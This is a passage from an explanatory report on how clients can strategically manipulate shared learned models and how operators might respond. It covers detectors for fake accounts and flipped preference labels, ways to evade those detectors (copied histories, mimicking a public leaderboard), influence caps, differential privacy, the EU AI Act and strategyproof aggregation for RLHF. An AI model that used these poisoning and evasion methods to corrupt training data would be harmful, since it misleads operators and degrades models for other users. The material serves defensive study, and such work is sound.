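where m is the number of loans in the average, δ measures how costly it is to borrow at an artificial rate, and a is the strength of the fine. A fine with a equal to δ halves the shift, and one nine times as strong as δ cuts it by 90 percent. Only an infinite fine would eliminate it, and Coulter and colleagues assume a limit because very large fines could bankrupt a bank. Collusion also remains possible.

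Honest banks would sometimes pay fines too, because their loan rates vary for ordinary reasons. The administrator could return enough money through the random loans to make the average net fine zero. The model also assumes that banks know each other's borrowing costs, which is only roughly true.

### What carries over to learned models?

The operator of a learned model may know as little about its clients' outside interests as LIBOR's administrator did. A bank might want a higher rate one day and a lower one the next, depending on its trades, so nobody could identify its motive from its reports alone. A company that contributes to a shared model for valuing houses might own many houses, or be about to buy them. A tiny error could be worth a lot of money to that company even if the model remains accurate for almost everyone.

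Replacing opinions with transactions works only for some client data. A signed lease or a completed purchase costs money to fake, whereas a thumbs-up is free to fake and no transaction would show whether the user really liked the answer. A hospital's label on an X-ray is also an opinion, though a later biopsy might confirm it. Keeping a coding assistant's suggestion is somewhere between an opinion and a transaction, because a programmer who keeps bad code has to deal with the problems it causes.

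Weighting by size doesn't work as well in federated training either, because a hospital can gain weight in the average by copying its X-rays, while a bank has to borrow more money.

Fines would be harder to set fairly in federated learning. The banks that Coulter and colleagues consider all borrow in the same market, so a large gap between a bank's report and the comparison rate is suspicious. An honest children's hospital could be fined for a similar gap just because its patients differ from those of other hospitals. *Peer prediction*, which pays people according to how well their reports agree with or predict other people's, has the same problem.

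Proving what a client did to a learned model is also much harder. Anyone with the 16 reports could calculate how one of them had changed LIBOR, and in the Deutsche Bank case the courts did so to five decimal places. A neural network may have billions of weights that depend on thousands of clients over many rounds of training. To measure one client's effect directly, the operator would have to retrain the model without that client's data.

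## Can the operator detect strategic data or cap its influence?

Operators can catch crude manipulation, especially by fake accounts. But no test on the data alone can catch a strategic client who submits exactly what an honest client might have submitted. Operators can instead limit how much any client can change the shared model. This doesn't require accusing anyone, but it harms honest clients with unusual data the most.

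### Signs of manipulation

The simplest sign of strategic data is an unusual submission, such as a set of ratings far from what most people give the same items. Another sign is that accounts acting together have histories more alike than those of unrelated users.

Operators can also watch for sudden shifts, such as a burst of thumbs-down ratings on one subject from accounts opened last week. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulated feedback and falsified usage data among the threats companies should monitor continuously. A burst of complaints may be innocent, though, if the latest update broke something for those users.

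The most direct sign is a change in the model that the operator can trace to particular contributors. Retraining the model without each client's data would take far too long, but *influence functions* can estimate the result from a single trained model. The influence of rating i is

−gᵥ · H⁻¹gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on that rating, gᵥ is the gradient of the loss on a small set of trusted examples, and H is a matrix that describes how the training loss curves. A positive result means that giving the rating more weight would make the model worse on the trusted examples. An operator could add up these scores for each client. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, sped up the calculation by compressing the gradients. For 100,000 ratings, the compression took about 11 hours and the rest about a minute and a half.

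### How often do detectors succeed?

Some detectors of fake accounts in recommender systems do extremely well on standard tests. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first picks out users who closely resemble another user or who choose mostly unpopular items. A language model then classifies each of these users as genuine or fake, based on the titles and descriptions of everything they chose. In tests with films, news and clothing, this method caught between 99.4 and 100 percent of fake accounts on average and wrongly flagged between 0.07 and 0.51 percent of real users. Older detectors varied widely. On the film data, one caught 95 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of real users, while another caught 21 percent and wrongly flagged 17 percent.

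Li and colleagues trained their detector on examples of the same six attack methods used in the main test. It also caught at least 96 percent of fakes made by two methods absent from its training data. But all these fakes came from programs that invent a user's history, and a manipulator can copy a real one instead.

In *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*, Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) tested a detector on fake accounts. Each account copied a real user's whole history and swapped in one to three items that the attacker wanted to promote. The detector used the recommender's numerical summary of each user. The table shows the chance that the detector gave a random fake account a higher suspicion score than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

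| Data | Invented histories | Copied histories | Copied histories, direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Amazon (musical instruments) | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| CiaoDVD (films) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The last column is for a much simpler check, which compares users' lists of items directly to find near-duplicates. It works because the recommender's summary makes users with similar lists hard to tell apart, while the lists themselves still show which accounts are almost the same. But the check also flags the real user who was copied, because that user is as much a near-duplicate as the fake. In one MovieLens test with 91 fakes, 90 real users had a fake as their closest match.

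This check would also miss the organised fans who add a favourite song to their own playlists. Like a copied history, a fan's history is genuine apart from one song, but no second account matches it.

Detection is harder still for people's ratings of language model answers. Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons between pairs of answers and reversed some of the labels to favour longer or more flattering answers. Their method for detecting the reversed labels scored 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, on the same scale as the table. They then applied it to the original labels and asked people to check the 100 most suspicious. The checkers judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 too close to call, compared with 13 wrong among 100 labels picked at random.

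The method is therefore useful for choosing which labels to check, but deleting everything it flags would discard many good ones. As few as 50 trusted examples were enough, but they had to suit the kind of distortion the operator was looking for. When they came from a different dataset, the score fell to 0.62. Other detectors did much worse against a deliberate attack on an image generator. According to *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), detectors based on reward scores caught at most 8.6 percent of poisoned comparisons while wrongly flagging 5 percent of clean ones, when flagging at random would have caught 5 percent.

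### When the manipulator knows the test

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) examines defences for Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers is better. One defence uses past votes to estimate how likely an honest visitor would be to produce a given user's voting record. It flags the user if that record is less likely than 99 percent of simulated honest records.

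This catches a manipulator who always votes for one model and votes at random when that model isn't shown. But the ranking is public, so he can easily avoid detection by following it in all his other votes. The operator could publish a slightly wrong ranking and look for users who copy its mistakes. Larger errors would make this work better but make the ranking less useful to everyone else.

Quality scores have a similar weakness. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Users who pay attention should prefer the stronger model more often, while those who click at random will choose each half the time. The operator can then keep only the attentive users' ratings. In Cai and Li's model, a user picks the stronger model's answer with probability

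½ + η(μ − ½),

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and μ is how often the stronger model's answer really is better for that user's questions. If a user picks the stronger model 60 percent of the time, η could be 1 and μ 0.6, or η could be 0.2 and μ 1. The ratings alone can't show which, so Cai and Li bring in outside knowledge about μ.

The method is meant to find careless users. If a strategic user judged carefully on every subject except the one he wanted to influence, he would look very attentive, and the operator would keep all his ratings.

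### Why most flagged accounts are honest

Even a very accurate detector mostly flags honest users if manipulators are rare. Suppose 100 of a million accounts are strategic, and a detector catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 99 manipulators and 9,999 honest users, so only about one flagged account in 100 is strategic. The Chatbot Arena test would have about the same problem, since it flags roughly 1 percent of honest voters by design.

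Li and colleagues' error rates are much lower, but their tests had one fake account for every 100 real ones. If only 100 of a million accounts were manipulators, a detector that matched their best average result would flag all 100 along with about 700 honest users. With their worst average result, it would flag about 5,100 honest users. For half of the flagged accounts to be strategic, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest user in 10,000.

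A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. If it were equally accurate, 98 manipulators and about 100 honest users would fail both. In practice the mistakes are likely to overlap, because an honest user with very unusual tastes may fail both tests.

How the operator responds to a flag therefore matters a lot. Banning 10,000 honest customers to remove 99 manipulators would be absurd, but leaving all flagged customers' ratings out of the next training run might be acceptable, since they could still use the service.

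### When honest and strategic data are identical

Better detectors can't solve the whole problem, because an honest client with rare needs and a strategic client can submit identical data, as in the example of the five hospitals. Any test that flagged 90 percent of these strategic clients would also flag 90 percent of the honest clients whose data matches theirs.

Swarup and colleagues prove a version of this for detectors that work from a summary of each user. If honest and strategic users have the same range of summaries, no such detector can do better than chance. More detailed data help only if the two groups differ in the details.

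Data that changes over time raises the same difficulty. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study models that learn from one batch of data after another. If an attacker keeps shifting a fixed share of the batches, the shift can look exactly like a real change in the world. They prove that, for a common family of training methods, in some cases no choice of settings guarantees that the model settles on the right answer. A guarantee is possible if the attacker poisons only a limited number of batches. Their defence compares each update with the previous one and rejects batches that cause suspicious jumps.

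Checking whether each item is true isn't enough either, because strategic input can be entirely truthful.

Operators therefore need evidence from outside a client's own data, such as other drivers' reports or a later biopsy. Evidence of motive usually has to come from outside that data too. In the LIBOR cases, it came from traders' messages.

### Limits that apply to everyone

An operator who can't tell clients apart can limit all of them. Clipping and medians do this for federated updates, and a cap on ratings per account does it for feedback. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives a formula for the cost of an attack that needs N votes when each account can cast m:

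(N/m, rounded up) × cost per account + N × cost per vote + preparation.

A cap of 20 votes per account would force a manipulator who needs 3,000 votes to use 150 accounts instead of one. If each account required a phone number that costs $5, he would pay $750. Caps therefore work best together with identity checks, which make new accounts expensive. Most honest people already have a phone number or email address, but some may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous.

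Neither measure stops a group of real people, such as Connor's neighbours or an artist's fans. A cap also gives little protection on an obscure subject, where 20 dishonest ratings may outnumber all the honest ones. Honest people lose some influence too. If the operator set the cap at the number of votes a typical user casts, the most active half of users would lose votes.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes a limit on individual comparisons. Before training, the operator calculates how far each comparison would move the model if someone had reversed its label, then removes the K comparisons with the largest possible effect. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer won, so the operator needn't guess who lied. If the attacker reversed at most K of the N labels, those that remain can shift the training gradient by no more than

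Kδ/(N − K),

where δ is the largest effect of any remaining comparison. The drawback is that the operator throws away influential comparisons even when nobody has lied. The guarantee also covers only reversed labels, so it wouldn't stop the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, which adds new ratings.

Delaying a release gives other clients time to contradict false data, and lets the operator test the new model on fixed questions first, as Cursor does with its benchmark. But the test may miss a narrow change. If the manipulated subject comes up in one of every 10,000 questions, a random test of 1,000 questions has only about a 10 percent chance of including it. Delay also means the model learns about real changes later, and a week would be too long for a traffic app that has to report road closures.

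### Influence that clients have to earn

A fixed cap treats a reliable rater of ten years' standing like a new account. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe an alternative they introduced in 2007, the *influence limiter*, which ties a rater's influence to his record:

1. A rater scores a book, and the system changes its prediction of how much a particular reader will like it.
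2. When the reader later rates the book, the system checks whether the change made its prediction better or worse.
3. The rater gains credit if the prediction improved and loses credit if it got worse.
4. The system limits his influence on the next book so that he can't do more harm than his credit covers.

Each new account starts with a credit of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand and c is the total damage it will accept. Suppose the error on each book runs from 0 to 1. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, each account starts with 0.001. Even if all 1,000 are fake, their net damage can't exceed the error from getting one book completely wrong.

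This protection makes the system ignore some useful information from honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami prove that the amount lost per rater grows with log(n/c), so protecting against a million fake accounts loses only about twice as much information from each honest rater as protecting against a thousand. They also prove that any system with this kind of protection must have a loss of that order. If a manipulator can create unlimited accounts, the system would have to ignore everyone, so identity checks are still necessary.

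A rater who wants as much influence as possible should build up credit by rating honestly, but he can then use that credit to mislead. A seller could rate 200 other books honestly and then promote his own. The system's predictions would be no worse overall, because his honest ratings improved them first, but a rival author would still lose sales. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) describes the same weakness in a reputation score for Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X rate each other's notes on misleading posts. It adds that a coordinated group could shift the estimates of which notes are good, and so change the standard used to judge everyone's record. The influence limiter is less exposed to this second problem because it judges raters against the reader's own later rating.

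### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result. Its original purpose was to stop anyone from working out a person's data from the result, but it also limits manipulation. Take any two datasets that differ only in one client's data, and any set of possible models. A training method is differentially private if

P(the model is in the set, given one dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(the model is in the set, given the other).

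The smaller ε is, the less any client can influence the result. Operators limit this influence by capping each client's contribution and adding random noise to the combined result. If 1,000 clients each report a number from 0 to 20, one client can change the mean by at most 20/1,000 = 0.02. A standard method adds noise to the mean with a typical size of 0.02/ε, which is 0.2 when ε is 0.1. Methods for training neural networks usually give a slightly weaker guarantee, with a tiny chance that a client's influence exceeds the limit set by ε.

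The same inequality limits what a client can gain by lying. Suppose a client's benefit from the model is never negative and averages $1,000 when the client is honest. Lying can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so it can multiply the average benefit by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, that is a factor of 1.105, so the best lie gains at most about $105. The argument works for any benefit that depends on the model and is never negative, whatever the client's motive.

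The guarantee weakens quickly for groups. Changing the data of k clients is like changing one client's data k times, so the factor becomes e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, ten colluding clients could multiply the probability of the outcome they want by up to 2.7, and 50 clients by up to 148, which is hardly a limit. One client with 50 ratings could also reach a factor of 148 if the operator protects each rating instead of each client. The ε values of repeated releases also add up, so ten releases with ε = 0.1 each give a total ε of 1. This is a serious problem for a model that changes several times a day.

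Another problem is that small pools need more noise. With ten clients instead of 1,000, one client can change the mean by 2, so the noise would have a typical size of 20, as large as the whole range of reports. Differential privacy therefore works best in huge pools, where most clients have little reason to lie, and is least practical in a pool of ten hospitals or competing firms, where the incentive to lie is strongest.

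### What unusual clients lose

Some honest users are more likely to be falsely flagged than others. Suppose 5,000 of a million users speak a minority language. A detector that flagged 1 percent of honest users at random would flag about 50 of these speakers. If it instead flagged the 1 percent whose data looked least like ordinary use, it could flag most of them. Li and colleagues' first filter flags people who choose mostly unpopular items, and they stay flagged unless the language model clears them.

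Caps can also hurt small groups. A major language may have thousands of users who give a few ratings each, while a minority language may rely on five enthusiasts who give hundreds each. A cap of 20 ratings per user would barely affect the major language but would remove most of the minority language's feedback. Differential privacy has the same drawback because it limits the influence of true and false data alike. Protection strong enough to keep ten colluding clients from changing the model much would also limit what it learns from ten honest patients with a rare disease.

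These losses can compound. If the model gets worse for a minority, some of its members will stop using the model, and the next version will be trained on even less of their data.

An operator can reduce the effect by measuring reliability separately for each audience. Resnick and Sami's system tracks how well a rater predicts the tastes of a particular reader or group, so someone with rare tastes can still earn influence over recommendations to similar people. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* gives a theoretical guarantee for people who must decide whether to deal with each other. The guarantee limits the damage each bad participant can do to every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes. But a small audience provides little evidence about who is reliable, so newcomers may need longer to earn influence there.

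### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity rules for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. A shared model for reading X-rays would probably count as high-risk, but a song recommender or coding assistant generally wouldn't. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

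The EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers high-risk systems that keep learning after their release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. For example, a recruitment model might recommend few older applicants and then learn from the resulting lack of older employees. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that such feedback loops can change the data a model receives, so that they no longer match its training data. The rule concerns the system's own outputs, so it would apply to a client's false data only indirectly.

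The poisoning rule is more relevant because it requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. However, the same paragraph introduces these measures as protection against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. A hospital that sends misleading updates to a model it helps to train is an authorised participant, so it is unclear whether the rule covers the hospital. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page calls for measures against data and model poisoning without saying who the attacker must be, but it isn't legally binding. The operator might still have to act under Article 15's more general requirement that high-risk systems perform consistently throughout their lifetime.

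## Can an aggregation rule make honesty the best choice without payments?

An aggregation rule such as the median can make honesty the best choice when clients only need to agree on one number. This is much harder for models with many weights, and the rules researchers have found either rely on strong assumptions or can be far less accurate than a rule designed for honest clients.

### Why no client can beat a median

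A rule is *strategyproof* if no client can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In the earlier example, three firms share a forecast and have true values of 10, 10 and 16. Under a mean, the third firm could get the result it wants, 16, by reporting 28. Under a median, the result is 10, and the third firm can't change it because the other two reports are both 10.

The same holds for any odd number of clients with *single-peaked* preferences. This means that each client has a favourite result, its peak, and likes results less the further they move from the peak in either direction. Suppose a client's peak is p, and the median is m when it honestly reports p:

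- If m equals p, the client already has its favourite result.
- If m is above p, any other report up to m leaves the median at m. A report above m either leaves the median where it is or raises it, which takes it further from p.
- If m is below p, the same argument works in reverse.

With an even number of clients, the operator has to decide in advance which of the two middle reports to use, because averaging them would again give clients a reason to lie.

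*Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black with this result in 1948. Moulin's *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980) studied which other rules have the same protection. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) restates his theorem that every strategyproof rule that treats all clients alike is a median of their reports and some fixed extra numbers, called phantoms. For example, if the operator added two phantoms at 12 to the three firms' reports, the result would be 12 unless all three firms wanted a higher number or all three wanted a lower one. But the operator has to choose the phantoms before seeing any reports, so this works well only if 12 is a good guess.

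### What the honest third firm loses

| Rule | Result | Error for each firm at 10 | Error for the firm at 16 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, everyone honest | 12 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| Mean, third firm reports 28 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 72 |
| Median | 10 | 0 | 6 | 36 |

The third firm's error is 6 under the median, compared with 4 under the mean if every firm reports honestly. But firms may not report honestly under the mean. When they could report only numbers from 0 to 20, their exaggerations also brought the mean to 10. The median leaves the third firm no worse off than that, and no firm has to work out a false report.

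The median can fit a large minority poorly. If 51 clients want 0 and 50 want 1, the median is 0 and the total squared error is 50, compared with about 25 for the mean of honest reports. This is close to the worst case, because the median's squared error is never more than twice that of the honest mean. Chen and colleagues prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a factor smaller than 2.

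### From one number to a formula

*Regression* fits a formula that predicts a number from known features. *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) gives the example of the fashion chain Zara, which forecast demand partly from shop managers' requests. According to a study quoted in the paper, managers often asked for more than they needed, especially when they suspected a popular item was running short.

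Suppose three shops have 1, 2 and 2 display tables for a new coat, and their managers expect to sell 20, 30 and 20 coats. Head office predicts each shop's sales as w times its number of tables. The usual method, *least squares*, picks the w that minimises the sum of the squared errors. Here w is 13.3, so the first shop gets a forecast of 13.3 coats. If its manager reports 80 instead of 20, w rises to 20 and the shop gets the forecast of 20 coats that he wants.

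Dekel and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if head office minimises the sum of the absolute errors instead of the squared errors. In the example, w is then 15, even if the first manager reports 80. His lie adds exactly 60 to the total error for any w below 20, so it doesn't change how those values of w compare. Exaggeration works under least squares because a report has more influence on w the further it is from w.

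The absolute-error method is even *group strategyproof*, meaning that no group can misreport so that one member gains and none loses. However, the proof assumes that each manager controls one number, cares only about the forecast for his own shop, and can't lie about the features (here, the number of tables).

In a laboratory study by Perote and colleagues (2015), participants misreported more under least squares than under a strategyproof method of fitting a line, according to *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

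### Why more weights make honesty expensive

Without payments, Dekel and colleagues get much weaker results for clients that care about more than one prediction, such as a hospital that contributes thousands of X-rays. Their method for some simple families of formulas is approximately strategyproof, but its average error can be three times the lowest possible. For richer families, they give strong evidence that no method can be both approximately strategyproof and approximately accurate.

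Taking the median of each weight separately doesn't solve this, because a prediction depends on several weights at once. Suppose that for client A's typical patient, the model predicts the sum of two weights, and the right answer is 4. A's own best weights are (2, 2), while the other two clients report (0, 1) and (0, 5). If A is honest, the medians are 0 and 2, so the model predicts 2. If A reports (2, 4), the medians are 0 and 4, so the model correctly predicts 4. A can't change the first median, so it lies about the second weight to compensate.

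Other rules also stop discouraging lies in higher dimensions. For a single number, an operator can use the 40th percentile of the reports instead of the median without rewarding lying. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the equivalent method for fitting a formula does reward it. They also found a mistake in an earlier paper's proof that a family of line-fitting methods was strategyproof, and had to add stricter conditions.

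Accuracy also falls, even when each client cares about only one prediction. Huang and colleagues prove that with d adjustable coefficients, the best strategyproof rule can, in the worst case, have d + 1 times the squared error of least squares on honest data. For a single number, d is 1 and the factor is 2, as with the median. With 20 coefficients, the factor is 21. It may be much smaller on real data. Their rule minimises absolute errors, but gives more weight to clients whose predictions the formula can change most easily. Huang and colleagues leave neural networks as an open question.

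Randomisation can reduce this loss of accuracy. If clients want to minimise their average absolute error, Huang and colleagues' best randomised rule keeps the factor below 2 for any number of coefficients. For a single number, the operator uses the mean half the time and a randomly chosen client's report the other half. If the firm at 16 reports 28, the mean becomes 16, but the operator might pick the firm's report of 28 where it would have picked 16. These effects cancel out, so the firm's expected error is 4 whether or not it lies.

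But this depends on exactly how much clients mind large errors, which an operator rarely knows. If the same firm wants to minimise its expected *squared* error, it can reduce that from 20 to 18 by reporting 19. Huang and colleagues prove that with such clients, randomising the rule cannot improve on the factor of d + 1.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The median works because single-peaked preferences exclude many ways of ranking the results. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, covers cases without such a restriction. It has three conditions:

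- People may rank the options in any order.
- At least three options can win.
- The rule picks one winner from the rankings, without using chance or payments.

Under these conditions, either one fixed person's favourite always wins, or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting.

Even a median doesn't always make honesty the best choice when preferences aren't single-peaked. Suppose a hospital's favourite cut-off for a blood test is 16. It could also work with 10, which another of its machines uses, but not with anything in between. If two other hospitals report 10 and 12, an honest report of 16 makes the median 12, which the hospital can't use. If it reports 10 instead, the median is 10, which it can use.

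### Labellers who want different things

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply these ideas to training on people's preferences. In their model, k labellers with different goals train one *policy*, the rule by which a model chooses its answers. Each labeller compares n pairs of answers. Every answer has d known features, such as length or politeness, and a labeller values it at

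(his weight for feature 1 × feature 1) + … + (his weight for feature d × feature d).

A labeller usually picks the answer he values more, with some random variation. The operator wants the policy with the highest average value to the labellers. A strategic labeller makes his comparisons as if he had different weights.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one such labeller can nearly destroy the value of the policy under an existing method called Pessimistic Social Welfare, which in effect adds up the labellers' estimated values. Suppose ten labellers care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh cares only about humour, with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about emojis. The model can answer in one of two styles:

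| | Accuracy | Humour | Emojis | True total value | Estimated total if the eleventh labeller lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Style B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |

If everyone is honest, the method chooses style A. If the eleventh labeller acts as if he cared only about emojis, with a weight of 1, the method chooses style B. He gains 0.01, and the total value falls by 99 percent.

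This example is a constructed worst case, unlike the experiments in which users' ratings changed real models. The lie works because the other labellers' preferences are so weak that one person's strongest possible claim outweighs all ten. It would fail if each of them gave accuracy a weight of 1.

### Why any strategyproof method can do badly

A strategyproof method would stop this lie, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any such method can do k times worse than the best policy. Their proof turns an election into a training problem with one prompt, where each candidate becomes a possible answer with its own feature. Each labeller values his favourite answer at 1, his second choice at slightly less, say 0.99, and the rest at almost nothing.

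A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, it must either obey one fixed labeller or only ever choose between two answers. With ten labellers, both can go badly wrong:

- **One labeller decides.** His favourite is answer 1 and his second choice is answer 2. The other nine like answer 2 best and answer 1 least. The method picks answer 1, which is worth about 1 in total, although answer 2 is worth 9.99.
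- **Only two answers can win.** If all the labellers prefer other answers, both are worth almost nothing.

Picking a labeller at random doesn't help in the worst case. If the ten labellers have ten different favourites but share a second choice, each favourite is worth about 1 in total, while the second choice is worth 9.9. Gibbard extended the theorem to rules that use chance, and Kleine Buening and colleagues use this extension to rule out every other random method.

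These examples work only if labellers disagree sharply about what is best. If most labellers want similar things, even one labeller's favourite policy may suit nearly everyone.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues then propose a method that avoids the impossibility by making an extra assumption. It has five steps:

1. For each labeller separately, find the weights that best explain his comparisons.
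2. Around this estimate, mark out a region of other weights that are also plausible. The region shrinks as the labeller makes more comparisons.
3. Take one plausible set of weights from each labeller and find the median for each feature. Repeating this for every combination gives a set of possible medians.
4. For each policy the model could follow, find its lowest value under any of these medians.
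5. Choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

The extra assumption is that the average features a policy can achieve form a *hyperrectangle*, a box with any number of dimensions, so the operator can adjust each feature without affecting the range available for the others. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if its median weight is negative.

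Each feature thus becomes a separate vote between two options, and the theorem applies only when there are at least three. A labeller who wants more humour can't gain by pretending to want less, and exaggerating doesn't help because his vote still counts for the same side. In the impossibility proof, by contrast, choosing one answer ruled out all the others.

If the operator knew the weights that labellers chose to report, the method would be exactly strategyproof. It has to estimate them from noisy comparisons, so a labeller may still gain a little by lying. With probability at least 1 − δ, his gain is no more than a constant times

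κ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n).

Here κ is larger when his comparisons reveal little about some of the things the model could do. If κ stays the same, making this limit ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many comparisons. Labellers may still exaggerate how strongly they feel, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that their error bound still holds when they do.

Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and a similar measure of coverage, the bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one is

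√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The first term shrinks with more labellers, but the second grows unless each labeller also makes many more comparisons. With 100 features, reducing the first term to 0.1 takes 10,000 labellers, and reducing the second to 0.1 as well would then take a trillion comparisons from each of them. The method may do much better than its bound, but the guarantee provides little assurance for a training run of realistic size.

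The first term also depends on the median weight approaching the average weight as more labellers join, which is reasonable if tastes are spread evenly around the average. But suppose 60 percent of labellers slightly dislike a feature, with a weight of −1, and 40 percent strongly like it, with a weight of 3. The average is 0.6 and the median is −1, so the method would minimise a feature that it should maximise, however many labellers took part. The strongly affected minority loses for the same reason as the firm at 16.

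### How closely does this resemble a real language model?

Assuming that labellers' values are linear still leaves room for complicated preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that values need to be linear only in the chosen features, and that the operator can add more complicated features. If people like long answers to hard questions and short answers to easy ones, the operator can add a feature that combines length with difficulty. But each new feature raises d, which raises both of Kleine Buening and colleagues' bounds.

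A bigger problem is that the features must be known in advance, whereas a neural network learns its features during training. If it learns them partly from clients' feedback, a client could influence the features, which the proof doesn't cover.

The box is also unrealistic for many features that people care about. A model can't easily be both more detailed and briefer, or refuse more of the dangerous requests without also refusing some harmless ones. When features conflict like this, labellers can again gain by misreporting.

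Finally, each labeller in the model compares many pairs chosen by someone else. Ordinary chatbot users rate too few answers for their weights to be estimated, and they can write the requests themselves. The method would better suit a small group of hospitals or companies that each made thousands of comparisons to set a few fairly independent traits of a shared model.

Wojtowicz and colleagues set aside the problem of estimating preferences and ask which rules would be strategyproof if people could report their weights directly. One such rule holds a separate vote on each pair of answers the model must choose between. Exaggerating a preference gains nothing because the vote ignores its strength. They also show that any strategyproof rule in their setting is equivalent to giving each person their favourite option from a menu that depends only on other people's reports. The median works this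 way too. If two firms report 10 and 16, the third firm's menu is every number from 10 to 16, but if both report 10, its menu contains only 10.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) treats strict strategyproofness as too restrictive for learning from preferences and instead offers a weaker guarantee, a limit on how much a group can gain by misreporting.

### Rewarding data with data

Firms can also have a reason to hide data from competitors, and an operator can counter this by giving more data to firms that contribute more. In the earlier example of two firms with 100 records each, hiding records gave a firm an advantage because it still received everything its rival declared.

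Colin-Mourre and colleagues propose a contract that removes this advantage. It gives each firm just enough data to improve every firm's precision by the same percentage, so their market shares stay in the same proportion. The firm that declares the most records receives everyone else's. The others receive enough to reach

P(total declared) × P(own declared)/P(largest declared),

where P(n) is the precision of a firm with n records. With P(n) = n/(n + 100), as in the example, two honest firms still receive each other's 100 records and earn 0.333 each. If one declares only 50, it receives about 17 records instead of 100 and earns 0.255. If it declares none, it receives none and earns 0.25.

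Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that a firm never gains by hiding records under this contract, provided that each additional record improves precision by less than the one before. Small firms may still find the terms ungenerous. If one firm has 100 records and the other has 300, the larger receives all 100 of the smaller firm's records, while the smaller receives only about 14 of the larger firm's. Precision rises by 6.7 percent for both.

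They tested the contract on hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia, dividing 20,000 records among two to ten imaginary firms. Sharing raised profits by 8 to 68 percent, with the largest gains when predictions were difficult and firms had similar amounts of data. The measured precision curves didn't fully meet the condition in the proof, but a single firm that hid records still gained at most 0.038 percent.

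The contract only deals with firms that hide data. Firms have to hand over the records they declare, so they can't claim records they don't have. But a firm could still falsify its data by inventing 100 bookings or altering real ones, keep accurate copies for itself and receive its rivals' genuine data in return. To prevent this, the operator would need a way to check the records. The model also assumes that firms' data differ only in quantity, so it doesn't cover a hospital whose patients are unlike other hospitals' patients.

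### When clients work together

A rule that no client can manipulate alone may still be open to manipulation by two clients working together. Suppose each of the three firms receives a separate forecast, the mean of the other two firms' reports. No firm can affect its own forecast, so no firm gains by lying alone. With honest reports, the firms at 10 each get 13 and the firm at 16 gets 10. But if the first firm reports 22 and the third reports 10, the first gets 10 and the third gets 16, which are the forecasts they want. The second firm also gets 16, so its error rises from 3 to 6.

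Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantee also covers only one labeller at a time. Suppose the operator can set two features anywhere from −1 to 1, and three labellers have these weights:

- A: (3, −1)
- B: (−1, 3)
- C: (−1, −1)

Both medians are −1, so the policy sets both features to −1, which is worth −2 each to A and B. If A and B both report (3, 3), the policy sets both features to 1, which is worth 2 to each of them. C's value falls from 2 to −2. The deal raises the total value here, but A and B would gain just as much if C's weights were −5, and the total would then fall from 6 to −6.

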